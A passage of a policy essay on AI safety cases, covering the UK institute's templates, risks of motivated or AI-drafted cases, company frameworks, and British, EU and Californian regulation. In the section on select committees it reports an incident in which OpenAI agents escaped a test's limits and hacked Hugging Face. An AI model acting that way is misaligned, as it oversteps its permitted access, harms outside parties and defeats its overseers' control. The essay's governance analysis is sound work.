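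Experience in older industries gives this objection considerable support. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns inspectors about a "good news culture" in which authors play down uncertainty. The expert judgement they rely on usually favours the claim, although some experts ought to conclude that the plant needs improvement. Haddon-Cave warned that a diagram with "the system is safe" at the top can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

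Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly, and that a good one gathers evidence about risk throughout development. This is true of an ideal safety case, but the nuclear and military examples come from industries with long experience and, in the nuclear case, a regulator with legal powers. If people writing safety cases in these industries still slip into arguing for the expected answer, AI companies can hardly assume they will avoid it.

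The defeaters and blank evidence boxes in the institute's drafts offer some protection. But the institute had no product waiting for release, while a company that fills in the same boxes will often have one, along with managers who want a particular answer.

The pressure would be greatest if the standard were very high. In a separate January 2025 post, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt considers a standard that might require a company to show that its chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime was below 0.25%. If a company could not honestly meet such a standard but needed a safety case to release its model, its staff would have a strong reason to work backwards from the required number.

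### Documents that nobody has understood

Barrett and colleagues, in their August 2026 paper on understanding, doubt that companies still learn from writing their own safety cases, which is the usual argument for making them do it. A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its authors understood the system. Now companies are under pressure to decide quickly, and AI tools can write documents that look coherent even if no person has thought them through.

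A template probably adds to this problem. It shows what a finished case should look like and which parts need text, so a developer could use an AI model to produce a plausible draft in minutes. Even if the case were correct, the executive who approved it would be poorly placed to notice when new evidence had made it wrong.

Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker write a short case about their own understanding. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why the company has framed the decision that way. For each subject, the decision-maker must show that they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and says whether it matters. For the cyber template, an assessor might ask an executive to predict what would happen to the conclusion if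 an attacker could run the model forty times longer than the testers did.

The team tried the method on two scenarios, including the hypothetical robotics company. This led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument, which is the kind of learning that engineers hope authorship will bring. They also designed tests of an executive's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone. Executives might learn to rehearse good answers.

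### What changes when the author is the state

Most of these objections would also apply to templates written outside government. The cyber template would still lack the same argument if the Centre for the Governance of AI had written it alone, and an executive could approve a company's own template without understanding it.

State authorship adds a problem when the body that wrote the outline, or one close to it, later judges the safety case. Suppose a developer follows the official outline carefully and the reviewer finds a danger that the outline left out. To reject the case, the reviewer has to admit that the government's advice was inadequate, and the developer can reasonably complain that it did what was asked. The FDA reduces this problem by describing its guidance as non-binding and by requiring each manufacturer to search for hazards beyond the official tables. The institute avoids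 it for now because it does not approve or reject models.

Official authorship also gives a template more authority than the government may intend. Companies are less likely to compare a government template with others than they would a think tank's, so if it omits a danger, every company that uses it may miss that danger too. After an accident, a company could also try to share the blame by saying it had followed the official argument. Nuclear law largely removes that excuse by making the duty holder responsible for whether the safety case is adequate, whatever advice it received.

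There are still good reasons to involve the state. Government may know about attack methods that companies do not, and the institute has tested models from several competing developers and has no product to sell. These advantages help more with identifying threats and finding faults in arguments than with constructing the argument for a particular model, because the developer's engineers know far more about that model.

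Creating a separate regulator would help, because the institute could then give advice without judging the results. But a new regulator with few experts of its own would probably still treat the institute's outline as the normal way to argue. Nuclear and medical regulators suggest a safer division of work, in which the state publishes risk limits, known threats and common mistakes, and each company has to build its own argument. Under that division, the list of defeaters is the most useful part of the cyber template for a government body to keep publishing, because a developer cannot answer them without thinking about its own model.

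## Use by developers and in law

No AI company appears to have published a safety case that fills in the cyber template or builds on the debate sketch. Barrett and colleagues published a completed part of the template, but for a fictional developer. Companies may have used the drafts in confidential work with the institute.

The low uptake has several causes. By April 2026, the best models had become too capable for the cyber template, so the companies developing them could no longer use it. Nobody can yet produce the evidence that the debate sketch requires. The control sketch suits today's frontier models better, but publishing a completed version might help attackers by revealing a company's safeguards. No authority requires companies to write any of the three.

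### Safety cases in company policies

Companies have adopted the general idea more readily. Google DeepMind uses the term in its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 edition requires staff to write a safety case before the external launch of any model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, which are thresholds of dangerous ability. An internal governance body decides whether the case is adequate. The company also extended the requirement to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

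Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and advises the company's leaders. Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases because they argue from stated claims to an overall judgement of risk.

At each company, employees write the argument and their own leaders act on it. Outsiders such as METR have reviewed some of Anthropic's reasoning, but they could not stop a release. The public also learns little about a particular model from a written policy. Even the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming could not tell whether it had influenced a decision.

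Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for their own systems. These policies fit that description. A template from a public body could give outsiders a common standard, but only if companies could not drop it when it became inconvenient.

### What a British regulator would need

Britain regulates offshore oil and gas through safety cases. To do the same for frontier AI, it would need a legal duty on companies to submit them, a limit on acceptable risk, a reviewer who understands the evidence, and someone with the power to reject a case. Britain has much of the expertise, but none of the necessary laws are in place.

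No British law requires an AI developer to submit a safety case. In January 2025, the government agreed with a Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation. It promised to consult shortly on rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). In April 2026, an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive abilities. Narayan, then a junior minister, replied that rules should apply at the point of use for nearly all AI systems.

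Regulation at the point of use works reasonably well for a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, because a health regulator already oversees the hospital. It works badly for the misuse described in the cyber template, because no regulator oversees the criminal using the model. Only the developer can test the model beforehand and decide whether to release it.

A minister told Parliament that the government had included data centres in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill because of the cyber risks they face, according to Westminster Brief. Protecting a data centre from attack is useful, but it does not require anyone to show that the models running there are safe.

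The institute's drafts leave it to others to set a limit on acceptable risk, and nobody in government has set one. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. According to Rough, experts also still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Ministers could still set a provisional limit, as governments do in other fields where the science is unsettled, but they would have to defend it in public.

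Safety cases need a competent reviewer, and the institute is the obvious candidate. Its access to models has improved without legislation. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee was concerned by reports that the institute could not test some models before release, although companies had agreed to such tests at the Bletchley Park summit. In 2026 a minister described the institute as one of the only laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models.

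That record is the best argument for voluntary access, but voluntary access covers less than a regulator would need. A company that lets the institute test a model does not have to show it the documents behind a safety case, such as internal incident reports or the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The company can also stop cooperating at any time.

No British body can block the release of a frontier model on the grounds that its safety argument is weak. Such a power would mainly let Britain control access to its own market, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Once a company abroad publishes a model's weights, a British refusal would do little to stop people in Britain from downloading them.

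### The select committees' proposals

*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) describes how MPs began examining these gaps on 13 October. They first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how the companies work with the institute. The institute appeared last, alongside senior officials.

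The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November. The committee praises the institute's work but says the institute "is not a regulator". The MPs add that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give access to new models, disclose incidents or act when the institute's assessment differs from their own.

The MPs identify ten gaps in Britain's framework and make recommendations on each. The table shows how filling each gap could affect a safety case. The right-hand column is an interpretation, not the committee's wording.

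| Gap | What filling it could change for a safety case |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | The top claim would have an agreed meaning. |
| Statutory access to models | A reviewer could repeat the company's tests. |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Someone outside the company would check the argument. |
| Controls on internal deployment, training and containment | The argument would have to begin before release. |
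| Safety evidence before release | The company would have to produce a case, or something like one. |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Reviewers would learn when a premise had failed. |
| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | A weak argument could delay a product. |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Open-weight developers would face a stricter test. |
| Liability and redress | A company would have more to lose from a careless argument. |
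| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff could report that the company ignored its own case. |

Controls on internal deployment would probably change the institute's drafts most. The cyber template supports a decision to deploy a model, but some of the incidents that worried MPs happened before that stage. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised one in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. A safety case written for the day of release would have come too late to address this. Onwurah asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient.

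*Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs, says Britain may need five approaches together: targeted regulation of known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. A general duty to prevent harm would fit safety cases best, since each developer would have to explain how it had met the duty for its own model. The MPs also insist that government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. That supports the institute's choice to leave the limit out of its template, but ministers have not yet made that decision.

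The MPs also think Britain could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems work safely. A widely used British template might help, but a government that hopes to sell assurance abroad has some reason to prefer checks that customers can easily pass.

Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had gone further on institutions, calling for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee objected that powerful developers can pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, even when those users are badly placed to find or prevent the danger. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including duties of due diligence on developers and a ban on AI that infers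 people's emotions.

The institute's drafts would be of limited help to the regulator this committee has in mind. The committee focused on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, but ministers had placed questions of bias outside the institute's remit in 2025. For example, a company could show that its model gives no useful help to hackers and still sell a system that profiles prisoners unfairly. The new regulator would need different arguments, with evidence from the places where people use the system.

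### The government's answer and the institute's letter

The government had published no response to the human rights committee by 17 November, three days after the two-month deadline. Its general position was noncommittal. Narayan (2026), who had since begun attending Cabinet as AI minister, told Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, in September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

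The prime minister, Andy Burnham, was more definite when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November. He had just received the letter from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, dated 29 November. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham reads out two passages.

In one passage, the directors write that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They say it is highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. In the other, they say they believe, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Neither passage mentions safety cases, but if the directors are right, a safety case will go out of date sooner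 and a reviewer will have less time to read each one.

Burnham then proposed four principles:

- People should keep control at every level, and be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
- Everyone should aim to get the most good from AI, which includes keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

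Independent verification would matter most for safety cases, but Burnham did not specify the terms on which its value depends. An expert who works inside a company can see how staff use a model, including whether they follow the procedures on which a safety case relies. But the expert depends on the company for a desk and a security pass, and may come to share its view of the risks. Byrne raised a related difficulty, that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now thought intervention was needed.

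He presented the principles as the start of a conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also describes an appeal to other nations. In the meantime, the principles create no duties for companies.

### What Europe and California require

The European Union and California already require developers to document much of what would go into a safety case. Neither makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model.

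Developers can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, a company with one of the most capable models gives the European Commission's AI Office a report justifying why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This requirement is similar to listing defeaters, and a developer could reuse parts of the institute's template to meet it.

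The code also covers who within a company is responsible for risk, which neither the cyber template nor the debate sketch addresses. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's technology department, companies must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. A developer could satisfy much of this on paper and still have managers who ignore bad news, but an inspector would know whom to question.

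California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies mainly on public disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It thus sets a numerical threshold for severe harm, which the institute and Google DeepMind had both avoided doing. It does not specify how likely such harm may be before a company must hold a model back.

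| Requirement | Britain | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written argument | None | A report to the AI Office justifying the remaining risk | A public framework and a summary of the risk assessment |
| A limit on risk | None | Set and justified by the company | Severe harm defined in law; acceptable likelihood left open |
| A reviewer | The institute, if the company agrees | The AI Office | No official review before release |
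| Power to act | None aimed at frontier models | The Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model | Fines for breaking the law |

Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the choices California makes as it implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. They will affect Britain, since most of the companies concerned will write one set of documents and adapt it for each government. A British rule that asked for a different kind of argument would give them more work. The extra work might be worthwhile if the argument showed why the evidence supports the conclusion, which a developer can leave out when summarising a risk assessment.

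### Whether one body should do everything

The institute drafts templates, tests models and advises ministers on the results. Some campaigners want it to regulate as well. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), in LabourList, argues that the institute's technical expertise makes it well placed to be the regulator. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* also calls for the institute to have a statutory footing and regulatory powers. The PoliticsHome article recalls that Peter Kyle had spoken of putting voluntary codes into law and making frontier companies release their safety data.

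Keeping the roles together has advantages. Few people can test a frontier model well, and a second public body would compete with the institute to hire them. Testers also find out which parts of a template no longer work. For example, the institute learned from its cyber ranges that models kept improving when they had far longer to work, and its staff could add that to the template without waiting for another organisation to publish it. Companies might also prefer to trust only one body with their secrets.

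A problem would arise if the institute also had to decide whether a model could be released. Suppose a company reports that its model solves 28% of a set of exercises, below a threshold of 35%, but the institute gets the same model to solve 45% with better tools. Today the institute can tell the company and ministers, and the company decides what to do. If the institute could refuse the release, the company could reasonably ask for another judge, because the institute would be settling a dispute between its own testers and the company, using a method its staff had helped to write.

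A power to refuse might also make the testing worse, because company staff who now share details of their safeguards with the institute might be less open if what they said could delay a launch. Parliament could compel companies to hand over models and documents, but getting engineers to volunteer weaknesses that nobody has asked about is harder.

AI companies help fund the institute's Alignment Project, which is sensible for a research body. But a regulator that ran a fund supported by the companies it judged would find it much harder to convince the public of its independence, even if the money never influenced a decision.

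In her September letter, Onwurah also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to go on chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency, while working for Anthropic. She asked whether some conflicts of interest are too serious to manage by stepping back from particular decisions. The same question would apply to an institute official who had helped write a template and then had to judge a company's completed version, though Onwurah's complaint was not about the institute.

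Ministers are another source of pressure. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the government's approach to AI had focused on growth. The institute now sits under the Cabinet Office, close to the people who want AI companies to invest in Britain. Its directors were able to warn the prime minister in November partly because advising him is their job. Deciding to block a popular model would be harder, because the department's ministers might want it released.

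Most of the benefits of combining roles come from having one body do the drafting and testing, and most of the dangers arise when that body also makes the final decision. Parliament could therefore leave drafting and testing with the institute and give a separate regulator the power to accept or refuse a safety case, within a risk limit that ministers set. The regulator could ask the institute to test a model and then question the results, much as a court questions an expert witness. It would need its own specialists to recognise when the institute was wrong, and some of them would have to come from outside the small group that wrote the drafts.
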